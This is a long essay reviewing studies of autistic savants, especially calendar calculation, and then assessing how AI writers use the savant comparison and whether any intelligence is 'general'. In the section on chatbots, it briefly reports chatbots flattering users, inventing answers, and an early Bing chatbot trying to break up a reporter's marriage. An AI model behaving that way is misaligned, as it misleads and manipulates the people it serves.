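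Researchers disagree mainly because they compare the skill with different things. Meilleur and colleagues list a survey in which parents of 125 autistic children reported skills that were outstanding for the child's general level of functioning in 42 per cent of cases. They also list a study of 100 autistic teenagers that found reading or number skills out of line with the teenager's own general level in 72.7 per cent. A teenager could meet that standard with an average reading score if the rest of their scores were low. By contrast, Treffert reserves the term "prodigious savant" for people whose skill would look like genius in anybody, and in 2009 he knew of fewer than a hundred alive.

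A rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it used. Rates based on parents' reports are also uncertain, because parents may overrate a skill or never notice it.

### How calendar calculation works

A calendar calculator hears a date, such as 8 October 2015, and names the weekday. Weekdays repeat every seven days, so the task comes down to finding how far the date is from one whose weekday is already known, and ignoring whole weeks. A few rules do most of the work:

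1. **Within a month**, the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th fall on the same weekday. 8 January 2015 was a Thursday, so 15 and 22 January were Thursdays too.
2. **Some months match.** In a year without a leap day, a date in October comes 273 days after the same date in January, which is exactly 39 weeks. 8 October 2015 was therefore also a Thursday, and so were 15 and 22 October. February, March and November match one another, as do April and July, and September and December.
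3. **Other months differ by a fixed number of days.** 1 March 2015 was a Sunday, 1 June a Monday and 1 September a Tuesday.
4. **From one year to the next**, a date moves forward by one weekday, because 365 days are 52 weeks and one day. It moves by two if a 29 February comes in between. 8 October 2016 was therefore a Saturday.
5. **After 28 years the calendar normally repeats.** The 28 single-day shifts and seven leap days add up to 35 days, or five whole weeks, so 8 October 2043 will be a Thursday. The rule fails across a year such as 2100, which has no leap day.

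To find the weekday of Christmas in 2015, a person could start from Tuesday 1 September. December starts on the same weekday as September, so 1 December was a Tuesday, and so was 22 December. Christmas Day was three days later, on a Friday.

None of these steps is difficult. *Dazzled by the Mystery of Mentalism*, a sceptical review of research on mental athletes, notes that calendar calculation appears much harder than it is. The puzzle is how savants learn the rules, since most cannot explain what they do and nobody seems to have taught them.

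### Rules or memory?

Someone who had memorised enough calendars could name the weekday of a date without using any rules, and several experiments were designed to test whether savants rely on memory or rules. In one, savants named the weekday of 1 November faster if the previous question was about 1 March than if it was about 1 September. March and November start on the same weekday in any given year, and Hughes and colleagues take the faster answers as a sign that savants know which months match. But matching months also have the same answer, and people may simply be quicker to repeat an answer they have just given.

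Heavey and colleagues (2012) avoided that problem by testing savants' memory for sets of dates. The savants remembered more when the dates shared a structural feature, such as falling on the same weekday, belonging to leap years or lying 28 years apart. They did no better when the dates were all Easter Sundays. A person who stored dates as a list of facts would be unlikely to benefit from a 28-year interval, so the savants had evidently organised their knowledge by the structure of the calendar.

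Some savants can also work backwards. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by* (Mottron, Ostrolenk and Gagnon, 2021) reports that a calendar calculator can list the years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as he can give the weekday of 31 July 1914. The case study *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* describes FC, an autistic man who thinks of the weekdays as musical notes, with C for Monday, D for Tuesday and so on to B for Sunday. When researchers tested him in 2011, he got nine out of ten past dates right and nine out of ten future dates, which went up to 2031.

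Memory still matters, especially for past dates. In a comparison reported by the British Psychological Society, autistic savants were faster and more accurate than non-autistic calendar experts for dates in the past fifty years and in the current month, but no better for future dates. The researchers suspected that the savants remembered past dates, while the other experts calculated every date.

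De Marco and Iavarone, in *Brief Report*, found both methods in one man, FB, who answered 98.2 per cent of questions correctly over a span of 40 years. He took longer for dates further into the future, as one would expect if he was working them out. For past dates, his speed did not depend on how long ago they were, and he seemed to answer by recalling events in his own life. Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, found that their two savants knew only a limited range of years, and that neither seemed to count from a few memorised dates.

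With practice, people can come to remember answers they once had to calculate. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* (Minati and Sigala, 2013) reports brain scans of YV, a mathematically trained man who is not autistic and can give the weekdays for up to 93 dates in a minute. His method takes about four additions and three divisions per date. He was right on 97 per cent of dates near the present, which he had practised most, and on 77 per cent of remote ones. Near dates mainly involved visual areas and areas linked to memory, while remote dates involved frontal areas linked to effortful thinking. The same person can therefore recall some answers and calculate others, and savants probably do too.

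Studies of music support a similar conclusion. In 1985 John Sloboda, Beate Hermelin and Neil O'Connor played two short piano pieces to NP, an autistic 19-year-old who did not speak. Straus recounts that NP reproduced the piece by Grieg better than the one by Bartók, which follows the usual rules of Western harmony less closely. When he forgot notes, he tended to replace them with others that fitted those rules. Unlike a tape recorder, which would have copied both pieces equally well, NP remembered music as trained musicians do, by grasping how it is put together.

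### Comparing autistic people with and without savant skills

To distinguish the traits that come with savant skills from those that come with autism, Hughes and colleagues compared 44 autistic adults who said they had a savant skill, 36 autistic adults without one, and 31 adults who had neither autism nor a savant skill. The savants claimed skills beyond those of the general population, most often in memory (26 people), mathematics (16) and art (16). Only three named calendar calculation.

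In the first experiment, everyone filled in questionnaires about their habits and ways of thinking. The savants scored higher than the other autistic participants on four measures:

- sensitivity to sounds, light and other sensations;
- "systemising", the drive to find rules and patterns;
- technical and spatial interests and abilities;
- a scale for worries and for taking time to get things "just right".

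The two autistic groups did not differ in social skills or communication, so the savants were not simply more autistic. The groups also did not differ in how much they focused on details rather than the whole picture. Results from a separate measure of attention to detail were inconclusive.

These results are only suggestive. Nobody tested whether the savants were as good as they said. Hughes and colleagues defend the self-reports by pointing out that people who claimed more skills also scored higher on the technical and spatial scale (a correlation of 0.43). But that scale is a self-report too, and it includes a question about being fascinated by numbers. People who list mathematics among their talents will naturally say yes. Savants scored higher on the main systemising questionnaire, but not on a shorter measure of the same trait.

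In the second experiment, 13 autistic savants, 10 autistic non-savants and 35 controls learned calendar calculation, a savant skill. None of the savants could already do this, and the groups were equally good at adding two-digit numbers. They learned the first three rules in the list above for the year 2015 in about 35 minutes of online lessons, with two minutes to memorise each rule. They then had to name the weekday for 40 dates. Half were easier because the month matched the one in the previous question.

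The savants got about 74 per cent right, the controls 77 per cent and the autistic non-savants 58 per cent, but these differences were not statistically significant. Guessing would have produced about 14 per cent, so ordinary adults can learn a good part of this skill in half an hour, at least for dates within a single year.

The savants were much slower, however. On the harder questions they took 17.8 seconds on average, while each of the other groups took about 12. On the easier ones they took 14.4 seconds and the controls took 10.4. Hughes and colleagues think the savants were checking their answers, which would fit their high scores for getting things "just right". They consider it less likely that the savants found the task harder, because the savants were equally good at addition. But adding 76 and 43 is not much like applying an unfamiliar rule about months, and the experiment did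 not record whether anyone checked an answer. With only 13 savants, a few slow people could also have raised the average a good deal.

### Explanations of savant skill

One explanation is that savants practise far more than other people. Julia Simner and colleagues, whose work Hughes and colleagues build on, attribute this practice to obsession. Francesca Happé and Pedro Vital suggested instead that people who take little interest in others have more time and attention left for a skill. If so, savants should have weaker social skills than other autistic people, but Hughes and colleagues did not find this. The "just right" scores fit the obsession explanation better, although Howlin and colleagues saw no link between repetitive behaviour and savant skill. Hughes and colleagues give that result little weight because it came from a questionnaire with only five questions, which covered several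 traits.

Richard Cowan and Neil O'Connor doubted that practice was enough to explain calendar calculation. Tes' *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* reports their point that the skill often appears suddenly between the ages of five and eight in children nobody has taught. But it may only seem sudden because adults notice it late, after a child has spent years with calendars. FC's parents knew he had been interested in dates since he was six, but they didn't know he could calculate weekdays until the researchers asked him.

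Practice can produce remarkable skill in people who are not savants. Minati and Sigala describe two undergraduates who became far faster at mental multiplication after at least 175 hours of training over three years. A researcher trained them, though, and practice alone does not explain why a child would choose to study calendars.

A second theory is that autistic people tend to see the parts of a thing before the whole, which might help a child notice single dates and the regularities among them. People who think this way should do well at Block Design, a test in which they copy a pattern with coloured blocks, because they can easily see the pattern as separate pieces. *Calendrical calculation and intelligence* (O'Connor, Cowan and Samella, 2000) reports that ten calendar savants had unexceptional scores on this test. Hughes and colleagues' questionnaires showed no difference either, so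 attention to detail looks like a common trait in autism that does little to distinguish savants. However, Hughes and colleagues mention earlier work in which savants focused on details more than other autistic people when the task was more engaging.

Laurent Mottron and his colleagues favour pattern mapping, which they call "veridical mapping". In their view, autistic children are drawn to material with a lot of repeated structure, such as letters, musical scales and calendars. They learn its rules without trying, then connect one structure with another. Absolute pitch connects notes with their names, and FC connected the seven weekdays with the seven notes of a scale. Mottron and his colleagues say a child can learn the rules from a limited number of calendars well enough to apply them to years whose calendars he has never seen.

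Hughes and colleagues treat their second experiment as evidence against this theory, because people who are good at detecting patterns should have learned the calendar rules more accurately. But the experiment is a weak test. The theory is about children who discover rules for themselves over a long time, while the participants were adults who had the rules explained to them and two minutes to memorise each one. Dawson (2011) concludes that autistic people sometimes master complex material spontaneously but seem to resist learning in conventional ways. If so, savants would be least likely to show an advantage when they are taught the rules.

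The explanations are largely compatible. Bennett and Heaton (2017), in *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants with autism spectrum*, found that child savants had very good working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and did better than other autistic children on tests of analytic skill. They propose that these abilities, together with obsession and focused attention, make pattern mapping possible. This combination seems more plausible than any single cause, but it is harder to test because almost any result would fit some part of it.

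### Does savant skill depend on general intelligence?

Another theory is that savant skills come from separate mental modules, parts of the mind that each do one job and work largely on their own. If calendar calculation had its own module, a person could be brilliant at it while the rest of their thinking was poor. Heavey (1997) discusses several versions. Michael Howe stressed how independent human skills are of one another. Hermelin and O'Connor accepted some independence but thought general intelligence still mattered. Mike Anderson proposed that the speed of a basic mental process limits most thinking but does not limit some modules.

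O'Connor, Cowan and Samella found that IQ predicts how good calendar savants are at their skill, which it should not do if the skill were wholly separate from intelligence. Their ten savants had IQs from 50 to 97, and those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more of the calendar's regularities. The savants' speed also correlated with their scores on a timed test of matching symbols to digits. The researchers concluded that the talent depends on intelligence.

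Ten people are too few to say how strong this relationship is. IQ does not seem to determine who becomes a savant. One of the ten had an IQ of 50, and most people with an IQ of 100 have never learned to calculate calendars. Hughes and colleagues cite a comparison by Sven Bölte and Fritz Poustka, who found no difference in standard intelligence between autistic savants and other autistic people. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* summarises a study in which exceptional skills were not significantly linked to intellectual disability. There may be a minimum IQ, however, since nobody with a non-verbal IQ below 50 met Howlin and colleagues' criteria for a savant skill.

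IQ may also be a poor summary of such people's abilities. Straus notes that many savants do better on the parts of an IQ test that involve memory and spatial organisation than on the verbal parts, a difference that a single total hides. TR, an autistic boy with an exceptional musical memory, had an IQ of 105, slightly above average. On the whole, the evidence suggests that outstanding skills are partly independent of IQ. A person with a low IQ can acquire such a skill, but the abilities that IQ tests measure still affect how far it develops.

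### Sacks's prime-number twins

The most famous apparent example of a separate module comes from the neurologist Oliver Sacks. In *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat* (1985), he described John and Michael, autistic twins who could name the weekday of almost any date but could not reliably add or subtract. He wrote that he once found them exchanging six-figure numbers with evident pleasure, and later discovered that the numbers were primes, divisible only by one and themselves. He came back with a book of primes and offered the twins an eight-figure prime. Before long, he said, they were exchanging twenty-figure numbers, which he could not check for primality.

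If this happened as Sacks told it, ordinary arithmetic could hardly explain it. But the account depends on Sacks alone, and he published it almost twenty years after he first met the twins. The psychologist Makoto Yamaguchi questioned it in 2007, partly because of the book of primes. Sacks said it went up to ten-figure primes, but a complete list would contain about 455 million primes and, at a thousand to a page, fill about 455,000 pages. Sacks might have had a book with only some of them, but he could not have used it to check every number the twins came up with. In December 2025 Rachel Aviv reported in *The New Yorker* that Sacks had admitted in his private journals to inventing some details in his case histories, which is another reason not to base a theory of the mind on this one.

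There is better evidence for a more modest skill with primes. In 1990 Hermelin and O'Connor described tests of a young autistic man who did not speak but could recognise and generate primes, though ones far shorter than twenty figures. In a later study with Anderson, they argued that he was probably using the known method of trying to divide a number by smaller primes. Like the calendar savants, he seems to have found a rule that works and become very fast at applying it.

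## How AI writers have used the savant comparison, and where it fails

Writers on AI have compared machines with savants since at least the 1990s, for different purposes. Some use the comparison to classify narrow systems, and others use it to deny that such systems are intelligent at all. Writers have also used it to explain how minds are built and to warn about dangerous software, and more recently some have called chatbots savants. Most of these writers picture a savant as a person with one brilliant skill and little else, but the experiments only partly support this picture.

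### A label for narrow systems

The glossary of Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) defines an "idiot savant" as a person or system with great skill in a narrow area and little competence elsewhere, and gives Deep Blue as its example of such a system. Kurzweil meant the term as a classification and took Deep Blue's skill at chess for granted. The entry resembles his 2005 definition of narrow AI, but it also covers what a system lacks.

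In 2008, Douglas Lenat compared programs to savants because he thought they had expertise without common sense. Unlike Kurzweil's label, this comparison suggests a remedy, which is to supply the missing common sense. Cyc, the enormous database of common-sense facts that Lenat began building in 1984, was meant to do this.

Lenat's diagnosis fits expert systems such as MYCIN, but it fits people less well. A calendar savant may find many things hard, but he knows that a cup falls when he drops it and that rain makes people wet. Cyc's engineers had to type in facts like these.

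### A model of how minds are built

*The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (Tooby, 2015) applies the comparison to all minds, including ordinary human ones. John Tooby was a founder of evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities by the problems our ancestors faced. His "iron law" is that "a program that makes you intelligent about one thing makes you stupid about others".

Tooby argued that the world contains far more structure than any brain can hold, so evolution favoured small shortcuts that work well for one kind of thing, such as moving objects or facial expressions, and ignore almost everything else. He concluded that no master algorithm for general intelligence exists and that adding more neurons or transistors will not produce one. In his view, intelligence grows when specialised programs, which he called "idiot savants", work together and make up for one another's failures.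 The range of problems that the combined programs handle badly shrinks but never disappears.

Bundling creates engineering problems. The system needs a way to determine when each program will help and when it will do harm. Because the programs store information in different forms, it also needs a way to translate between them, and it needs rules about which program can override another. For example, Tooby described being halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, where his terror of falling conflicted with his need to keep moving to a safe place.

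The iron law combines a plausible claim, that a program specialized for one task is useless for others, with a doubtful one, that it makes its owner worse at them. A program for reading faces is useless for chess, but it would make its owner worse at chess only if the two programs competed for space or interfered with each other. Programs did interfere in the cliff example, but Tooby gave no reason to think that this always happens.

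His prediction about size has not held up well either. Schneider (2024) points out in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that researchers overcame problems that had seemed decades away, such as understanding ordinary language, just by making models larger. Tooby's defenders could reply that a 10,000-fold increase in scale did little to raise scores on the first ARC test.

Human savants are also a poor model for Tooby's specialised programs. Those programs evolved over many generations to do particular jobs, but the Gregorian calendar dates only from 1582, which is too recent for anyone to have inherited a program for it. Calendar savants must therefore be using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

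In 2005, the electrical engineer Subhash Kak used savants in *Artificial and Biological Intelligence* to argue against a "monolithic mind", in which a single central system does all the thinking. He relied on Sacks's story of the prime-number twins, which is weak evidence, but his examples of brain injury are better. Some patients can write but cannot read, and others have trouble only with numbers. Brain injury can therefore impair one ability and spare others, rather than affecting every use of language and the most difficult uses most. Kak adds that separate modules are only part of the explanation, because these abilities interact closely in normal behaviour. This fits the finding that calendar savants with higher IQs tend to be better at their skill.

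### A reason to deny that machines are intelligent

The harshest use of the comparison is by Nadin (2017), in *"In folly ripe. In reason rotten" Putting machine theology to rest*. Mihai Nadin, who studies how living things anticipate the future, was responding to the excitement over AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An action is intelligent only if whoever performs it understands what it means.
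2. Savants perform their feats without any idea of what they mean.
3. Neural networks can match every such feat, and they don't understand what they are doing either.
4. Therefore neither the savant's feats nor the network's are intelligent.

Nadin's examples of savant feats are memorising telephone directories and knowing how many matches have fallen from a box. The second example probably comes from Sacks's report that a pair of twins called out "111" as soon as a box of matches fell. Nadin also compares neural networks with the painters of Dafen in China, who mass-produce copies of van Gogh and Monet. He doubts that the painters understand the pictures as the original artists did.

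The second premise is wrong about the savants psychologists have tested. NP, the young pianist, relied on the rules of Western harmony, and calendar savants rely on the structure of the calendar. Nadin could answer that following rules differs from understanding their meaning, which for him involves a whole culture. But by that standard, much ordinary arithmetic would not be intelligent either.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that disputes over whether AI "understands" often come from different assumptions about what understanding requires. Some people look for successful performance, and others look for the right internal processes. Savants do well by both criteria, so Nadin's verdict on them depends on his choice of a third criterion.

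The case against machine understanding can be made without savants. A January article from the University of Sydney (2026) made a similar point with a calculator, which solves equations faster than any person without understanding mathematics. This is a better example than Nadin's, because nobody has found evidence that a calculator understands anything.

Nadin also made a prediction that turned out badly. He wrote that if neural networks could be used to explain protein folding, "never mind anticipate" it, then so could an engine or a hammer. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, a neural network, predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could determine them. This does not strictly refute Nadin's thesis, because predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how the protein folds into it. But it does count against his claim about anticipation, which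 he had treated as the more difficult task.

### A warning about systems that are not general

In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, defines a "savant" as any computing system that greatly exceeds people in only one or a few domains. He gives a protein-folding program as an example, and a pocket calculator also fits the definition. He argues that such software can endanger civilisation without being general.

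Sotos argues that an intelligence with no connection to the world can do no harm, and that the danger comes from what it controls, such as weapons, laboratories or the means to persuade people. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he controlled the Soviet security services. People already control many dangerous technologies, so a malicious person with savant software could do what others fear from a superintelligence, and do it sooner. In one scenario in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine designs a deadly microbe and tricks people into making it. Sotos points out that a person who already had a laboratory would need only the design.

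He supports his argument with a formula for how long civilisation is likely to last. If N people are able to destroy it, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, there is an even chance that it will have collapsed after

ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

With 3,000 molecular biologists and a yearly chance of one in a million for each, this comes to 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist raises N to 3,001 and shortens the period by only 28 days.

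The result is much less reassuring if the superintelligence is more dangerous than a biologist. Sotos treats a superintelligence with a 5 per cent chance of destroying civilisation each year as equivalent to 50,000 more biologists. This does not greatly worry him, because he expects 50,000 people to have the knowledge first. But by his own formula, the machine would cut civilisation's projected survival from 231 years to about 13. Even if 50,000 people already had the knowledge, it would halve the projected survival from about 14 years to 7.

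Sotos's point about narrow software does not depend on this calculation. A program that designs microbes can be dangerous even if it can do nothing else, because its user can supply the general intelligence it lacks by buying the equipment, running the laboratory and deciding whom to attack. Sotos preferred "savant" to "narrow superintelligence" because the second term is wordier and conflicts with Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. His argument does not depend on what human savants are like.

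### A name for chatbots

The philosopher Schneider calls chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini "savant systems" because they are much better than people at some things and much worse at others. She still counts them as general intelligences rather than narrow ones, because they combine information from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. Dogs and octopuses are also general intelligences by this standard. But chatbots lack what she calls "strict AGI", which would make them indistinguishable from a normal person across cognitive tasks.

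Schneider doubts that AI will pass through a stage of strict AGI. Even if engineers corrected every weakness of a chatbot, it could still write a ten-page paper in seconds, which no person can do, and nobody would slow it down just to meet the definition of AGI. Someone who expects a humanlike machine to arrive before a superintelligent one could therefore miss what is happening.

Schneider's list of deficits includes invented answers, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, biases from the training data, and erratic behaviour, such as when an early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot tried to break up a reporter's marriage. These are mostly problems of reliability, and are not much like the deficits people associate with savants. A chatbot that flatters its users may still be able to correct them, and Schneider attributes the flattery to training on users' preferences.

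In an interview with Big Think, Schneider predicted that superintelligence will emerge from "savant-like systems linking together into megasystems". These megasystems sound like Tooby's bundle of programs, but Tooby thought that combining the programs' strengths without their weaknesses would take careful design. Schneider worries that the systems will influence one another in ways nobody planned.

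Schneider's paper appeared online in January 2026. A month later, Chilson and Schwitzgebel endorsed her criticism of the ladder from narrow AI to superintelligence and proposed the term "strange intelligence". The older phrase "idiot savant" is also still used. A blog post by the company Apolo applies it to models that did well at olympiad mathematics but failed an easy version of the river-crossing puzzle. In the usual version, a man must take three items across a river in a boat that holds only one of them at a time. In the easy version, the boat holds all three, so he needs to cross only once. Many models still gave the usual seven-step solution. The models included OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, which are no longer among the best. The leading ones scored 70 to 80 per cent on a set of such questions.

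Brandsit's *AI can get a PhD in physics* (2026) instead describes AI as a "brilliant polymath" who defends a doctorate in quantum physics on Monday and fails a shoelace-tying test on Tuesday. The article reports on Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which found that models could pass doctoral-level science exams but struggled to read an analogue clock. A polymath is good at many things, so this image is almost the opposite of the popular picture of a savant.

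### Testing the comparison feature by feature

Whether the comparison holds depends on the machine and the feature. The table compares human savants with Deep Blue and with the language models behind chatbots.

| Feature | Human savants | Deep Blue | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated peak | One outstanding skill or several | Chess only | Many strengths |
| Surrounding weakness | Ranges from severe to slight | No other abilities at all | Gaps scattered among the strengths |
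| Rule extraction | Often find rules without teaching | Engineers supplied the rules | Find rules in data, including false ones |
| Memory | Strong, and organised by structure | Exact storage | Very broad, but with invented details |
| Transfer | Little evidence | None | Some, but uneven |
| Background competence | Perception, everyday learning, usually language | None | Language and wide knowledge, with no everyday life |

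Deep Blue is closer to the popular picture of a savant than most human savants are, because its skill is isolated. Some of the autistic savants in Hughes and colleagues' study, by contrast, claimed more than one skill.

Weakness also takes a different form in each case. Deep Blue cannot attempt a conversation at all, whereas a person can attempt one and do it badly. A language model can attempt almost anything, but it may fail at a task very similar to one it does well. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes a test by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, which is 190, yet models did substantially worse on problems with details like this. The article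 points out that in people, one skill often predicts similar skills.

Nobody seems to have tested whether an irrelevant remark would confuse a calendar savant. But the limits researchers have found in savants, such as slower answers for dates far in the future, are easier to understand than a language model's failure on an arithmetic problem because it mentions that some of the kiwis are small.

The comparison works better for rule extraction, at least with machines that learn. Many calendar savants find the rules without being taught, and language models learn grammar from text without being given its rules. Nadin accepts that AlphaGo Zero discovered how to play well without help, but objects that the rules of Go already contain human knowledge. A calendar also contains human knowledge, yet a child's discovery of its patterns is still just as impressive.

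However, machines can learn the wrong rule. The Yale Review describes a network that identified malignant skin lesions very accurately, partly because photographs of malignant lesions often included a ruler. The savants' rules are about the calendar itself, as far as the experiments show.

When NP forgot notes, he replaced them with others that fitted the style of the piece. Similarly, a language model that lacks a fact often invents one that fits the pattern, and Schneider thinks such inventions may be part of how these models work. But ordinary people also fill gaps in their memories with plausible details, so the similarity is not specific to savants.

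Researchers have used much the same method to distinguish memory from skill in savants and AI models. They asked FC about future dates, whose weekdays he could hardly have remembered from experience. They can likewise give a model problems that appeared after its training ended. OpenAI's GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that the earlier ones were in its training data.

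Memorisation cannot explain everything that newer models do. Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026) reports that Liam Price, a 23-year-old amateur, used ChatGPT to solve a mathematical problem that had been open for 60 years. The model came up with the main idea, and mathematicians checked it.

There is little evidence on whether savants' skills transfer to other tasks. In Hughes and colleagues' experiment, savants who learned calendar calculation were no more accurate than the controls, so their other skills gave them no obvious advantage. Deep Blue's chess ability did not transfer to any other task. The evidence on language models has been changing quickly. In June, Lappin (2026) concluded in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* that they are mostly less efficient than people at learning and generalising in reasoning tasks. In September, GPT-6 Astra learned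 unfamiliar games in fewer moves than the human baseline on most levels, though with software that preserved its earlier reasoning. Lappin's conclusion no longer holds for those games, but it may still hold for other kinds of reasoning.

The comparison fails most clearly on background competence, which savants have and narrow AI systems lack. Even NP, who did not speak, could listen to a piece, find the keys and play it back. Savants also keep learning from meals, journeys and other people. FC would still recognise his parents and enjoy music if he forgot everything he knew about calendars, whereas Deep Blue would have no abilities left if it lost its chess program.

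A language model could still do a great deal if it lost any one of its best skills. Its abilities are broad with some gaps, which is nearly the reverse of a savant's single outstanding skill and low general ability. It also lacks things that savants have, including a body and, according to the University of Sydney article, the human ability to learn continuously from experience. "Savant" is therefore misleading for chatbots, even where Schneider is right that their strengths and weaknesses are unlike a typical person's.

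### Which side of the argument savants support

Both sides of the dispute over narrow intelligence can cite savants as evidence. Someone who believes in narrow intelligence can say that a calendar savant's skill is real, that he worked out the rules himself, and that a low IQ doesn't diminish either fact. Someone who thinks "narrow intelligence" is a contradiction in terms can reply that we don't call a person intelligent for one remarkable skill, so an isolated skill must be something other than intelligence.

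The psychological evidence favours the first argument, at least for people. The reply depends on savant skill being mechanical and cut off from the rest of the mind, and the experiments give little support to either assumption. Finding the structure of a calendar or a piece of music without instruction is a good example of what most people mean by intelligence, and a person with a low IQ score can do it.

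Savants are a poor precedent for narrow AI because their skills draw on memory, attention and reasoning that they also use for other things. They show that an outstanding skill can exist alongside serious difficulties, but they cannot show that a skill with no other abilities behind it is intelligent, because no savant has such a skill. Deep Blue had one, and whether to call it intelligent depends on what the word means and on how much it matters that engineers supplied the skill.

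## The opposite argument: that no intelligence is general

Some critics accept that intelligence can be narrow and object to the word "general" instead. In their view, nothing has ever had general intelligence and no machine will. In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A general intelligence could do well at tasks of every kind, or could learn to.
2. People can do well only at a limited range of tasks, mostly the kinds that helped their ancestors survive.
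3. Animals and machines have limits too.
4. Therefore no intelligence is general.

Hardly anyone disputes the third step. The argument depends on whether people are as limited as its supporters think and whether "general" has to mean "of every kind".

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known supporter of this argument. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in Paris in which he called "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer, because human intelligence is "quite specialized". He preferred "advanced machine intelligence". Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv gave the fullest statement of the case in February 2026 in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, where they urged the field to give up generality as its goal.

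### People as specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues describe two reasons people give for calling human intelligence general. One is that an average educated adult can do many kinds of things, such as planning, moving about, handling small objects and reasoning in the abstract. The other is that people can specialise in almost anything, from plumbing to mathematics. They consider both circular, because anyone who bases a list of tasks on what people do will find that people can do them.

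They explain the range of human abilities by evolution. Their evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks like walking are easy for people and hard for computers, while chess is hard for people and easy for computers. They infer that walking feels simple to us because our ancestors' survival depended on it. They think people adapt very well, but only within the range of tasks they evolved to handle.

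Their main example is Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest chess player of all time. They argue that he is good at chess only by human standards, since it is no longer particularly difficult to write a program that plays much better. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, LeCun said on a podcast in December 2025 that people are bad at chess because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

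Some rough figures show how large this handicap is. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking three moves ahead for each side means considering 35⁶, or about 1.8 billion, sequences. A person considering one sequence per second would need 58 years, while Deep Blue, at 200 million positions per second, would need about nine seconds.

Carlsen's weakness is real, but it concerns how well people play chess, and generality concerns how many different things they can do or learn. Legg and Hutter (2007) argue in *Universal Intelligence* that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, whereas Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. A person can be worse than a machine at every game and still be able to learn far more games.

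The claim about evolution also needs qualifying, because people learn calendar calculation, organic chemistry and computer programming, which are all too recent for anyone to have inherited a special ability for them. Goldfeder and colleagues mention echolocation as something animals do but people cannot do at a high level. Some blind people do learn to find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes, though much less precisely than a bat. Our evolved abilities are evidently useful for many things that evolution did not select for. We probably still do some of these things clumsily, and there are probably others we could never learn.

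### Blind spots

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people feel general, despite being so limited, because we cannot perceive our own blind spots. Columbia Engineering's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs Will Match and Exceed Human-Level Intelligence* describes an earlier talk in which LeCun made the same point, saying that all the problems we can imagine are "problems we can fathom or imagine".

This is a good reason not to trust the feeling of being general. But it applies equally to a mind with a vast range and one with a tiny range, so we can't use it to work out which kind we have. People also discover some of their limits. They can't hear ultrasound, but they worked out that bats use it and built instruments to detect it.

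LeCun has used mathematics to look for blind spots. Suppose a visual system receives a million yes-or-no signals and must decide whether they contain some pattern. There are 2^1,000,000 possible inputs. A pattern detector is a function that assigns yes or no to each input, so the number of possible detectors is 2 raised to the power of 2^1,000,000. A brain could compute only a minute fraction of them, and LeCun concludes that we are ridiculously specialised.

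The arithmetic is correct, but the same conclusion would apply to any physical device. Even ten signals allow 1,024 inputs and 2^1,024 detectors, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Almost all of these detectors follow no rule, so the only way to specify one is to list its answer for every input. A mind that could not learn such lists would be unable to learn nearly every possible detector, but it might still be able to learn all those that follow a pattern.

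### "General in a limited sense"

Chollet wrote in 2019 that human intelligence is general only in a limited sense. Goldfeder and colleagues call this "an inherent contradiction of terminology". They think that a limited intelligence is not general, and that a definition of AGI that uses human abilities as its standard therefore contradicts itself.

The argument that no intelligence is general works only if "general" means "without limits", and people seldom use the word that way. A general practitioner does not perform brain surgery, and a general store does not sell everything. "General" usually means broad rather than specialised, so "general in a limited sense" makes as much sense as "a general hospital with no burns unit". Like the claim that "narrow intelligence" is a contradiction, the argument depends on giving an ordinary word a stricter meaning than it usually has.

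Goldfeder and colleagues expect the objection that they are quibbling about words. They answer that words matter when they name the goal of a whole field, and that researchers have aimed to imitate people because they believe human intelligence is general. This is a reasonable argument for choosing a better name, even if the old name is not contradictory.

They propose three tests for a definition of the field's goal:

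- **Feasibility.** Somebody must be able to reach the goal, at least in theory.
- **Internal consistency.** A definition that claims to be general must describe something general.
- **Assessability.** There must be a clear way to measure progress.

Goldfeder and colleagues find that the best-known definitions of AGI fail. A group led by Dan Hendrycks defined it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, described it as a system able to do pretty much any cognitive task that people can do. Both definitions fail on consistency because they take human abilities as the standard. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform people at "most economically valuable work", which Goldfeder and colleagues think nobody could assess without an ever-growing set of benchmarks.

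### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

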